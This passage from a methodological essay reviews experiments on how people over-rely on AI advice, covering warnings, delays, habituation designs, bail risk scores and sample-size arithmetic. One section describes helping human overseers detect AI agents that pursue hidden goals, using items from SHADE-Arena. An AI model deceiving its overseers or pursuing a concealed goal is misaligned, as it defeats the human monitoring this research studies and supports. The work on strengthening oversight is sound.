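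| All meals: person picked the right ingredient | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The comparison between the first two columns supports the causal claim that holding back the advice reduced over-reliance in this part of the task. On the complete decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. People who had to think first were no more accurate across all meals. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so the published averages imply that correct choices fell from roughly 72% to 67% when its advice was right. The think-first versions seem to have made people less willing to follow the AI in general, as well as better at resisting its errors.

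Buçinca and colleagues attribute the result to analytical thinking, but the combined comparison cannot establish this. In the version with a button, people who didn't click never saw the advice, so it could not mislead them, however little they thought. The version with a 30-second wait is a cleaner test because everyone saw the same advice and explanation as in one of the simple versions, only later. If this version reduced over-reliance when analysed on its own, extra time would be a plausible reason.

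The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. Each participant used two of nine designs, three of them exploratory, so only about 47 people used each one. Buçinca and colleagues also recruited 260 people but excluded 49 who repeatedly chose ingredients that weren't on the plate. The designs could have affected who made these choices, so the exclusions could bias the comparison, as any selection after treatment can.

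In the student-records experiment, requiring a first answer made people more likely to accept wrong advice, which is a reason for caution about the requirement. People can find the bread by looking again at a picture of a meal, but a student's record doesn't show whether the student will graduate. More thought may help only when people can find the answer in the case itself, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

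### Changing how hard the advice is to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier, and do little otherwise.

Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Checking a highlighted path takes far less effort than solving a large maze, but hardly less than solving a tiny one. The researchers also minimized cues that might affect trust.

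In their first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths clearly reduced over-reliance in the hard mazes but not in the easy or medium ones. This fits the theory, but the theory predicts that the effects differ, and the evidence for that difference is weaker. On the scale of the statistical model, where zero means no effect, the estimated reduction was 1.74 in hard mazes and 0.92 in medium ones. The published intervals imply that the difference between these reductions could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.3. In the easy mazes, people needed little help and over-relied much less even without explanations, which left less over-reliance to reduce.

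Two follow-up studies changed how hard the explanation was to check. In one, the AI's path came as a list of directions ("left, left, up") instead of appearing on the maze, and over-reliance was higher. In the other, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. The researchers recruited the people for these studies later and compared them with participants from the first study, so neither comparison has the full protection of random assignment. Only 15 people saw the blue paths. The colour also came close to marking the answer as wrong, so it changed what people knew as well as how much effort checking took.

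The fourth study has the most convincing contrast. Each of 114 people solved some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, in random order. They over-relied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. A bonus gives people no information about the AI, so it probably didn't change how accurate they thought the AI was. The result supports the claim that people let through some errors they could have caught with more effort. It does not show that highlighted paths work by saving effort. The evidence for that is the comparison between hard and easier mazes, which is less certain.

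### A factorial experiment on reviewing AI suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; Harvard Data Science Review, 2026), the largest of these experiments, varied three parts of a review process independently. In it, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually prepared these suggestions by hand. Each person reviewed ten tables and either accepted the suggested figure or marked it as incorrect.

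The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight groups. Some participants had to type the right figure when they marked one as incorrect, and others did not. The AI's first three suggestions were all right for some participants and all wrong for others. Half could also earn a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone and contained four wrong suggestions.

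Having to type the right figure made people mark fewer suggestions as incorrect, so they missed more of the AI's errors but raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, though a regression that adjusted for people's characteristics showed no difference. Accuracy is a poor measure of performance if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it often does in safety work.

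This contrast supports the claim that people report fewer errors when reporting takes more work. Beck and colleagues interpret it as people saving effort, and a general reluctance to mark anything would explain why errors caught and false alarms both fell. But people who have to find the right figure may also discover that the AI was right, which would prevent false alarms for a better reason. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could add a group who must type something equally tedious, such as the table's title, whenever they mark a figure as incorrect. If this group raised as many false alarms as people who typed nothing, the drop in false alarms would come from finding the right figure.

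In this task, the accuracy of the AI's first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people treated its later ones. Three errors in a row should damage trust, but people had to spot the errors themselves, and many may not have. The result is therefore not clear evidence against trust as a mechanism. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if people had learned about the errors.

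The bonus had no clear effect either, unlike the maze bonus. If everyone had an equal chance of winning, it was worth an average of 7.5 pence for the whole task, whereas the maze bonus paid 50 cents for every correct answer. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best. The types of error people missed give some support to the last explanation. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and higher pay will not help people apply a rule they don't understand. However, each type of error appeared in different tables, so this comparison was not randomised.

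The abstract gives most weight to attitudes to AI, which the experiment also did not randomise. People who were sceptical of AI detected more errors, and attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The researchers measured attitudes a week before the task, so the task could not have affected the answers, but confounding is still possible, and fewer than half of the participants had answered the attitude survey. The finding may help an organisation choose reviewers, but it does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their work.

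### Help for people who oversee AI systems

People who oversee more capable AI systems often get help that combines more components. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people working alone with people who had one of two kinds of AI assistance. The tasks included detecting deception, and some items came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents may be pursuing a hidden goal. On those items, the majority vote of people working alone was right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the model GPT-5-mini.

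The researchers tested the assistance on the 191 items where the model was least confident. In one version, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct, compared with 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where they were wrong. The answers and explanations together seem to have helped mainly by supplying correct answers, with little sign that they helped people catch the model's mistakes.

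That pattern narrows down the mechanism, but it isn't enough to tell which part of the package mattered. Seeing two candidate answers might encourage people to compare them, or the explanations might account for most of the effect. A factorial version could separate these possibilities by showing one answer or two, with or without explanations.

In the other version, the model divided each problem into smaller questions and passed those it was unsure about to a person. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but not at all on the three sets of deception items. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. A component experiment could test this by still dividing each problem but changing the content of the smaller questions. One group might answer questions about the agent's assigned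 task, while another answers questions such as whether the agent opened a file the task did not require. If only the second group caught more deception, the content of the questions would be the likely reason.

### A two-by-two design for the warning

The same approach can test whether a warning works because of what it tells people or because it slows them down. *Establishing a causal chain*, a paper on methods in social psychology, recommends varying a process when it is easy to manipulate but hard to measure. It prefers mediation analysis only when the process is easy to measure but hard to manipulate. Thinking before accepting advice is hard to measure, but a designer can easily disable the "accept" button for ten seconds.

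The first factor is the content of the message. Half of the participants see "The AI's advice may be wrong", and the rest see a neutral message that looks the same. The second factor is the delay, which is imposed on half of each group. The invented figures show acceptance of wrong advice.

| | No delay | Ten-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral message | 60% | 50% |
| Warning | 45% | 45% |

Each question about the mechanism has its own contrast:

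| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the wording matter when people can answer at once? | 60% against 45% | 15 points fewer |
| Does a delay work without a warning? | 60% against 50% | 10 points fewer |
| Does the wording still matter when people have to wait? | 50% against 45% | 5 points fewer |
| Does a delay add anything to the warning? | 45% against 45% | No change |
| Does the delay change the effect of the wording? | 15 points against 5 points | 10 points smaller |

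These results would suggest that the warning works partly by making people pause, since its wording matters much less when everyone has to pause anyway. They would also give designers a reason to leave out the delay when there is already a warning, and neither conclusion requires a trust score.

The same pattern could also arise if 45% of people cannot find the error however carefully they look. Any two helpful features would then seem redundant once acceptance reached that level. Researchers can guard against this by using errors that most people in a pilot can find when told to look for one.

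Researchers should also run the same comparisons for correct advice, because the delay might make people reject more advice whether it is right or wrong. A neutral message may have some effect of its own, so measuring the total effect of introducing the warning requires a fifth group that sees no message.

### The price in sample size

Factorial designs are economical for some questions and expensive for others. Suppose N people are divided equally among the four groups, and outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of σ. To estimate the average effect of the wording, researchers compare everyone who saw the warning with everyone who saw the neutral message. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate varies by chance, is

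average effect of one factor: 2σ / √N

The same people also provide an estimate of the delay's average effect, with the same precision. The interaction is the difference between two differences, so the chance variation in all four groups adds up:

interaction: 4σ / √N

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as a main effect therefore takes about four times the sample.

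In the example, the average effect of the wording is 10 points, the mean of 15 and 5, and the interaction is also 10 points. The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming each person makes one decision and about half accept the advice.

| What the researchers want to detect | Total participants |
|---|---|
| Average effect of the wording, 10 points | 780 |
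| Effect of the delay without a warning, 10 points | 1,570 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 3,140 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 12,500 |

The second row needs twice as many people as the first because its comparison uses only those who saw the neutral message. The eliminated effect is an interaction too, so detecting the 7 points in the error-rate example would take about 6,400 people. Collecting several decisions from each person reduces all these numbers, although people may adapt to a warning they see repeatedly.

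A null result for the interaction in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that there is no interaction. With 780 people, the 95% confidence interval around an interaction would extend about 14 points in each direction. Researchers with a sample of that size can still estimate the average effects of the wording and the delay, and they should plan to report those instead of claiming that one works through the other.

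## Designs for people who use the system again and again

Most experiments on AI advice last one session, but people who oversee AI systems at work may see the same warning thousands of times. The hundredth warning may have less effect than the first. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, suggests that people may stop noticing a message that appears beside every answer, although it does not measure whether they do. Basse, Ding and Toulis (2019), in *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation*, give the example of promotional mail, which people gradually start to ignore. Repetition can also help if people learn where the AI tends to go wrong.

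### How one case affects the next

Researchers often randomise an intervention, such as a warning, separately for each case, so the same person sees it on some cases and not on others. This saves money because each person provides data for both conditions. It also assumes that a person's response to one case does not depend on what they saw on earlier ones.

Someone who reads "The AI's advice may be wrong" on the first case will probably remember it on the second, even if no warning appears there, so the unwarned cases don't show how people would behave in a workplace without warnings. The warned cases are misleading too, because someone who sees the warning on half the cases has less chance to get used to it than someone who sees it every time. Recruiting more people does not solve either problem.

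Crossover designs, where everyone switches conditions partway through, have the same weakness. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) recommends that researchers justify how much carry-over they consider plausible and report how much would change their conclusions.

### Four effects

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that allow for a person's history with the AI. Each one compares average outcomes at the same decision, number t, under two different histories:

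global effect = help on every decision up to and including t − no help at all

immediate effect = help for the first time at t − no help at all

habituation effect = help on every decision up to and including t − help for the first time at t

skilling effect = help on every decision before t but not at t − no help at all

When we add the immediate and habituation effects, the outcome with first-time help cancels out, so

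global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Wang and Baiocchi wrote these definitions for AI advice, but the definitions work equally well for a warning shown beside advice that everyone receives. The table gives invented figures for the twentieth decision, when the AI's advice is wrong.

| First 19 decisions | Twentieth decision | Accept the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | No warning | 50% |
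| No warnings | Warning | 38% |
| Always a warning | Warning | 47% |
| Always a warning | No warning | 54% |

The warning cuts acceptance by 12 percentage points when people first see it, about as much as the disclaimer did in Bo and colleagues' law-test study. Habituation removes 9 of those points, leaving a lasting effect of 3. The skilling effect is a rise of 4 points. People who no longer see the warning accept more wrong advice than people who never saw it, perhaps because they now take the absence of a warning to mean the advice is safe.

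Suppose researchers had instead randomised the warning case by case, showing it in half the cases, and suppose habituation and skilling effects grow in proportion to the share of earlier cases with a warning. By the twentieth decision, people would accept wrong advice 42.5% of the time with the warning and 52% of the time without it. The researchers would report a reduction of 9.5 percentage points, more than three times the lasting effect.

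A lasting effect of 3 points could also come from a weak warning that never wears off. Designers would want to know which kind they have, because they could reword a weak warning but might show a strong one less often. Similarly, if the benefit of AI advice fades, Wang and Baiocchi suggest offering it only on cases where it is most likely to help. If advice does harm at first and becomes useful later, they recommend practice sessions before people work on real cases.

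Comparing the effect in the first week with the effect in the tenth would not isolate habituation. Over ten weeks, the cases may become harder and people may gain experience that has nothing to do with the AI, so even a first-time warning could have a different effect by then. Wang and Baiocchi separate the two sources of change:

change in global effect since the first decision = change in immediate effect + habituation effect

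### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, researchers need people with each history at the same point in time. Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" design randomly assigns each person to always get the intervention, never get it, start getting it at a particular decision, or stop getting it at a particular decision. With five decisions, there are ten groups. The table shows four of them, with W for a warning.

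| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | W | W | W | W | W |
| Never | – | – | – | – | – |
| Starts at 4 | – | – | – | W | W |
| Stops at 4 | W | W | W | – | – |

At the fourth decision, comparing people who have just started getting warnings with people who have never had one gives the immediate effect. Comparing people who have always had warnings with people who have just started gives the habituation effect. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who have never had a warning gives the skilling effect. Most groups serve more than one purpose, because people who will start at the fifth decision still count as never warned at the fourth, and people who will stop at the fifth still count as always warned.

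The design extends an earlier one by Basse and colleagues, which had staggered starts but no staggered stops. Wang and Baiocchi also work out how many people each group needs to keep the worst possible error small. For 100 people making five decisions each, their formula puts roughly 15 in the "never" group and 12 in the "always" group, and has 42 start and 30 stop partway through.

Researchers who only want the global effect can get a more precise estimate by assigning each person to either "always" or "never". If colleagues are likely to discuss the warnings, researchers may have to assign whole offices or hospitals to each schedule. If some people quit because the warnings annoy them, the groups remaining at the later decisions will no longer be comparable.

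Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI stays the same throughout and gives a single recommendation. They acknowledge that this excludes language models, whose output depends on what users write and can adapt to them. A trial with a changing system can still compare groups fairly at each point in time, but it measures how people get used to that particular series of changes.

### What case-by-case trials get wrong

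Wang and Baiocchi calculated the bias that comes from randomising case by case under three simple patterns of behaviour. Under automation bias, people follow the AI more as they see more of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Under alert fatigue, they follow it less after each mistake they notice. Under gradual calibration, they learn to follow right advice more and wrong advice less.

The table applies their formulas to a long trial in which the AI is right 80% of the time and people receive its advice on half the cases. The coefficient for past exposure is 0.2, or −0.2 for alert fatigue. The outcome is the share of correct decisions, and the figures show how much repeated exposure changes the effect of the advice.

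| Pattern | Advice on every case | Advice on half of the cases | Error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | +12 points | +6 points | 6 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | −2.4 points | −1.2 points | 1.2 points too high |
| Gradual calibration | +20 points | +10 points | 10 points too low |

Automation bias improves accuracy here because the AI is right much more often than it is wrong, but over-reliance also rises. When people get advice on every case, repeated exposure makes them 20 percentage points more likely to follow wrong advice. The case-by-case trial would show an increase of only 10 points, and it would also underestimate the improvement in accuracy.

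A biased estimate can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased one that varies a lot by chance. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately only with more than about 830 people at a coefficient of 0.1, or 175 at 0.2. With alert fatigue, it took more than 5,800 people even at the stronger setting. Smaller trials may do better with another design if they need only the global effect. Randomising case by case cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions about how behaviour changes.

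Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people used an algorithm more than once to help them make decisions. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with exposure or lingered after the help ended. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each.

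The figure of 51 is approximate. Elicit, an AI tool, searched for and screened the papers and extracted the data, which one researcher then checked. That check changed the entry on repeated exposure for 36 trials, 22 of them from "no" to "yes". A second reviewer might have changed the total by a dozen or more, but it would still be a minority.

### Showing a judge a risk score

A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows the strengths and limits of randomising case by case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied one judge, who decided whether arrested people had to post cash bail or could sign a promise to return to court. Court staff used each person's age and criminal history to calculate risk scores. The judge saw the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even. The analysis covers 1,891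 people.

The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the scores, but showing the scores changed some decisions in each direction. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the experiment in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and published the counts used in the following table.

| Recommendation | Cash bail, scores hidden | Cash bail, scores shown |
|---|---|---|
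| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signed promise | 15% | 11% |

The researchers knew the recommendation for every case, even when the judge did not see it, so they could make this comparison without undoing the random assignment. Overall, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when he or she saw it.

To find out whether the decisions improved, Imai and colleagues sorted cases by what the arrested person would do under each decision. In "safe" cases, the person would attend court and commit no crime under either decision. In "preventable" cases, the person would miss court or commit a crime only under the more lenient decision, and in "risky" cases the person would do so under either one. Useful scores should make the judge stricter in preventable cases and more lenient in safe ones.

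Statisticians call these groups principal strata. As with always-passers, nobody can be certain who belongs to which group, but the experiment can still show whether the scores made the judge stricter or more lenient in each group. This requires that the scores affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that a stricter decision never causes misconduct. For example, if showing the judge the scores led more people to miss court, the judge must have become more lenient in preventable cases, because only those people's behaviour depends on the decision.

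Estimating the size of these effects requires a stronger assumption, that the researchers' records include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. The judge sometimes also heard about people's jobs and families, so this assumption is doubtful for the same reason as sequential ignorability in a trust study. Imai and colleagues estimated, under this assumption, that about two-thirds of people would attend court whatever the judge decided. They found that the scores had little overall effect in any group. There were hints in preliminary data that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards higher-risk men.

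### Counting errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues needed fewer assumptions because they considered only what people would do if released on a signed promise. A judge errs by releasing someone who then misses court, or by imposing bail on someone who would have attended without it. Nobody can count the second kind of error directly, because those people were not released on a promise.

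The experiment can still show whether the scores changed the number of such errors. Random assignment gives both groups the same share of people who would attend court if released, apart from chance differences. The judge either releases these people or imposes needless bail on them, so if the share released falls by one point, the share given needless bail must rise by one point.

In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, for example, 487 of the 943 people whose scores the judge did not see (51.6%) signed a promise and attended court, compared with 484 of the 948 whose scores the judge saw (51.1%). Needless bail therefore rose by about 0.6 percentage points, although we don't know from what level. Releases of people who then missed court rose by 0.2 points. Together, these two errors rose by 0.8 points, which chance could easily explain. The raw counts would also be compatible with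 a true change about 7 points higher or lower.

After adjusting for people's characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. They also compared the judge with a system that always followed the recommendation, which the experiment did not include. They could estimate only a range, not a single number, but even so, such a system would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did.

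Wang and Baiocchi propose sorting cases by the decision-maker's behaviour instead. In a "yielding" case, the person follows the advice after seeing it but would have decided differently without it. If seeing the advice never makes anyone decide against it, the rise in agreement equals the share of yielding cases. In the courtroom, that would be about 5.6% of cases, so seeing the scores could not have changed the judge's error rate by more than about 5.6 percentage points. The small effect on errors is less surprising given that so few decisions changed.

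### If the judge had seen every score

The judge saw scores for only about half the cases, whereas a court that adopted the scores would show them in every case. Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge's decisions depended on how many scores the judge had seen on the previous hearing day, and found no sign that they did (p = .71). But their simulations suggest that the test could reliably detect only an influence large enough to multiply the odds of a harsher decision by about 2.7.

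Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, raise a more basic objection. The judge's habits may depend on the overall share of cases with a score. That share stayed near one half throughout, and the test varied only which earlier cases had scores. If a judge paid little attention to the scores because so many were missing, the test could not have detected it.

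In the first model, judges become more willing to follow a recommendation as they see recommendations on more of their cases. Suppose the chance of following one is 20% plus 40% times the share of cases with a recommendation, and always following the recommendations would raise the use of cash bail by 30 percentage points. If judges see recommendations on every case, they follow 60% of them, and the use of cash bail rises by 18 points. In a trial that shows recommendations on half of the cases, they follow 40%, and the estimated effect is only 12 points.

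A trial that shows half of the warnings can also overestimate the effect of showing them all. If judges have a limited capacity to deal with high-risk cases, they may follow fewer recommendations as the number of high-risk warnings grows. In a third model, judges follow the algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes, so the result depends on the accuracy of the algorithm the researchers choose to test.

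Raji and Liu applied these models to the Dane County data with simulated judges. Changing how the scores were distributed among judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, and hardly at all for white men. The simulation shows how much the design could matter if judges behaved as the models assume, but it is not evidence that the real judge behaved that way.

They recommend randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges see many more scores than others. This requires a fairly large number of judges, because with one judge who always sees the scores and another who never does, researchers could not tell the effect of the scores from an ordinary difference between the two judges. The Dane County experiment had only one judge, so it could not have used this design or a double wedge.

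### Measuring a loss of skill

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) points out that people may do worse when an AI tool is removed just because the tool was useful, even if they have lost no skill. The skilling effect avoids this confusion by comparing two groups who both work without help at the decision in question. Comparing them at the same time also separates the effect of the AI from other changes over time.

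A before-and-after study has no such protection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. When working without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before AI assistance became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The drop could reflect a loss of skill, but the patients also differed between the two periods, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

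*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) comes much closer to measuring a skilling effect. One group had AI help with the first 12 problems and then lost it, while a control group worked alone throughout. After losing the help, the AI group solved fewer problems than the control group and skipped more. The first experiment excluded people who could not solve basic fraction problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check by submitting the AI's answers. This may have left weaker participants in the AI group, a problem the researchers addressed in a second experiment.

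Results are also harder to interpret when people choose whether to use the AI. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help did worse after it was removed. People who struggle with puzzles may be more likely to ask, so this does not show that the help harmed them. People also asked for more help when it cost less. A fairer test would randomise the cost and compare everyone in the low-cost group with everyone in the high-cost group, whether or not they had asked for help.

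An average skilling effect can also hide opposite changes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. When the trainees later made decisions without the AI, they repeated its bias but were slightly more accurate on the kind of case it had got right. If these changes cancelled out, the average would show no change, even though the trainees had learned a dangerous mistake.

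The first decision after the help disappears may reflect surprise or frustration as well as any loss of skill. In a double wedge, researchers can follow the people who lost the help early and see whether they recover. A gap that closes after a few decisions would suggest a temporary disruption, while one that persists would be better evidence of lost skill.

### Finding out why behaviour changed

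These designs use a lottery to decide each person's history, so they can show that earlier exposure changed behaviour, but not why, without any measure of trust. Wang and Baiocchi note that advice may lose its benefit because people rely on it too much or because they start to ignore it, and they suggest interviews to find out which. Researchers can often tell from the recorded decisions, since over-reliance makes people agree with the AI more and ignoring it makes them agree less. Interviews might be more useful for learning why people began to ignore the advice, if those people know the reason.

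An apparent loss of skill is also hard to interpret, because people may have become less able to do the task or less willing to try. The higher skip rate among people who lost their AI help suggests that some of them gave up on problems they might have been able to solve. Training would help people who can no longer do the task, but it might do little for those who have stopped trying.

In the warning example, people may have stopped noticing the message, or they may still read it but have learned that the AI is usually right. Researchers could add a component experiment that gives a random half of experienced users a warning that says the same thing but looks different. If the new version restored most of the original 12 points, inattention would be a plausible explanation, although some people might take a new warning as a sign that the AI had become less reliable.

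Trust still appears in this literature. Raji and Liu call their third model "low trust", but it contains no measure of trust, and the judges in it may simply have revised their estimate of the algorithm's accuracy.

People can change how they respond to AI advice even when the habituation effect on accuracy is zero. Suppose newcomers yield to the advice in 10% of cases, and the AI is right in 80% of those. The advice corrects 8% of all decisions and spoils 2%, a net gain of 6 percentage points. Later, the same people yield in 20% of cases, and the AI is right in 65% of those. The advice now corrects 13% of decisions and spoils 7%, so the net gain is still 6 points. Accuracy has not changed, but people now yield to wrong advice 3.5 times as often.

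## Which safety decisions these experiments can support

Suppose a hospital tests a warning on its own staff and finds that they accept fewer of the AI's errors. To decide whether to keep the warning, the hospital needs to know only the total effect on how staff respond to wrong advice and to right advice, not whether the warning lowered trust, prompted checking or slowed people down.

Other decisions go beyond what the trial tested. The hospital may want to shorten the warning or use it with a different AI system, and a regulator may want to require it in every hospital. Each of these decisions needs either good evidence about how the warning works or more trials. For a redesign, another trial is often easier, and an organisation that can test ten new wordings in a week has little need to know why one works. That knowledge is more useful when trials are slow, when there are too many versions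 to test, or when the AI system to be used doesn't exist yet.

### How the AI's error rate changes the answer

Even a well-measured total effect can support different decisions in different settings. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 45% and acceptance of right advice from 90% to 85%. Each question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, so people who reject the advice choose the other answer. The table shows the results for 10,000 pieces of advice.

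| | Half of the advice is wrong | 1% of the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, without and with the warning | 3,000 and 2,250 | 60 and 45 |
| Right advice rejected, without and with the warning | 500 and 750 | 990 and 1,485 |
| Correct decisions, without and with the warning | 6,500 and 7,000 | 8,950 and 8,470 |
| Change in accuracy | 5 points higher | 4.8 points lower |

If p is the share of advice that is wrong, the warning changes accuracy by 15p − 5(1 − p) percentage points, so it improves accuracy only if more than 25% of the advice is wrong.

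Accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often are not. When 1% of the advice is wrong, the warning prevents 15 accepted errors and causes people to reject 495 more right answers. It is worth having only if an accepted error costs more than 495/15 = 33 times as much as a rejected right answer. In general,

break-even cost ratio = (share right × fall in acceptance of right advice) / (share wrong × fall in acceptance of wrong advice)

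In some jobs, accepting wrong advice could easily be more than 33 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. For example, rejecting right advice may mean a colleague spends two minutes checking it, while accepting wrong advice may give a patient the wrong drug.

Researchers usually make the AI's errors common so that they can observe enough over-reliance. The AI was wrong about 4 of the 15 student records, half of the cars, and 4 of the 7 tables that counted in the emissions experiment. These shares are all above 25%, so a warning like the one in the example would look beneficial in any of those experiments but could still reduce accuracy in a workplace where the AI is rarely wrong.

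The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues shows the same problem with real data. Making people think before they saw the advice raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by roughly 5 points when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. If it had been wrong on 1% of the meals and people had behaved the same way, overall accuracy would have fallen by almost 5 points.

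When errors are rare, the decision depends mostly on how the intervention affects how often people follow correct advice, which many studies measure poorly. In the law-test study, people followed correct advice slightly more often with the disclaimer, but the difference could have been due to chance. Estimating a fall in this rate from 90% to 85% to within one point either way takes about 8,400 decisions in each group, even if the decisions are independent.

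People may also behave differently when the AI is nearly always right. Someone who sees one error in a hundred cases has less reason to look for errors than someone who sees one in two, so the 60% and 45% might both be too low for a workplace with a good AI. A trial with a realistic error rate would avoid this problem, but it would contain very few errors.

### Failures too rare to appear in a trial

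If people in an experiment catch all 300 errors they meet, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a miss rate of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When people miss none of n independent errors, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that they miss fewer than one error in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 errors without a miss.

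Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often the AI makes the error and how much harm each miss does. If the AI makes 1,000 such errors a year, ten go undetected. That may be acceptable if the errors are misspelt addresses, but not if they are lethal doses.

The 300 errors also have to resemble those that matter. In the emissions experiment, people caught most misspelt or invented figures but missed most errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Catching every error of the first kind would be very weak evidence that people can catch the second. If ten people each judged 30 errors, the result also depends heavily on those ten people, so the true upper limit on the miss rate for other staff could be well above 1%.

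Comparing two versions of an intervention is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers need about 4,700 errors in each group. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the two groups together would need more than 900,000 pieces of advice. Researchers can plant extra errors to reach that number sooner, but too many would make people unusually watchful. Planting a few among live cases over several months would be more realistic, as long as someone removes them before they do harm.

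Evidence about why an intervention works can help researchers choose which errors to plant. If a warning works by making people reread the case, for example, it should do little to help them catch errors that rereading cannot reveal. But this evidence cannot replace observations the experiments lack, so an organisation that cannot tolerate a single missed error needs a safeguard besides the person checking.

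### When following wrong advice is not bad judgement

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024; also titled *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) argues that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they gave those people enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best decision. It argues that most experiments do not meet this standard, so an organisation that finds over-reliance cannot use them to conclude that its staff are biased and need training.

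Participants need to know which answers they can give and how the researchers will score them. They also need to know how likely each outcome is given the advice, or have enough information to work it out. Researchers should then judge a decision by the information available at the time, not by the outcome. Someone who carries an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry.

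The same reasoning applies to AI advice. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on questions with two answers, and it disagrees with someone who is 65% sure of their own answer. If its errors are unrelated to the person's, the earlier track-record calculation gives a 68% chance that the AI is right, so the best decision is to follow it. A person who always did so in such cases would accept all of the wrong advice, and their over-reliance rate would be 100% even though they reasoned correctly. A participant who did not know the AI's accuracy could not do this calculation.

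Hullman and co-authors illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. Participants know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but they do not know how often flights are delayed or whether the confidence figure takes the prediction into account. People who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often. Because the researchers assigned the explanations at random, they can conclude that the explanations caused this, but not that the participants were biased, since even a rational person could not have worked out which flights to book.

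Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, to see how common this is. Their standard applied to 39 of the studies, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions. Participants did not have enough information in 25 studies, and the other 4 papers were too vague to tell. The proportions may have changed since then, and the sample covers only certain computing conferences. But the hotel-review experiment from 2023 has a similar weakness, because participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was wrong half the time.

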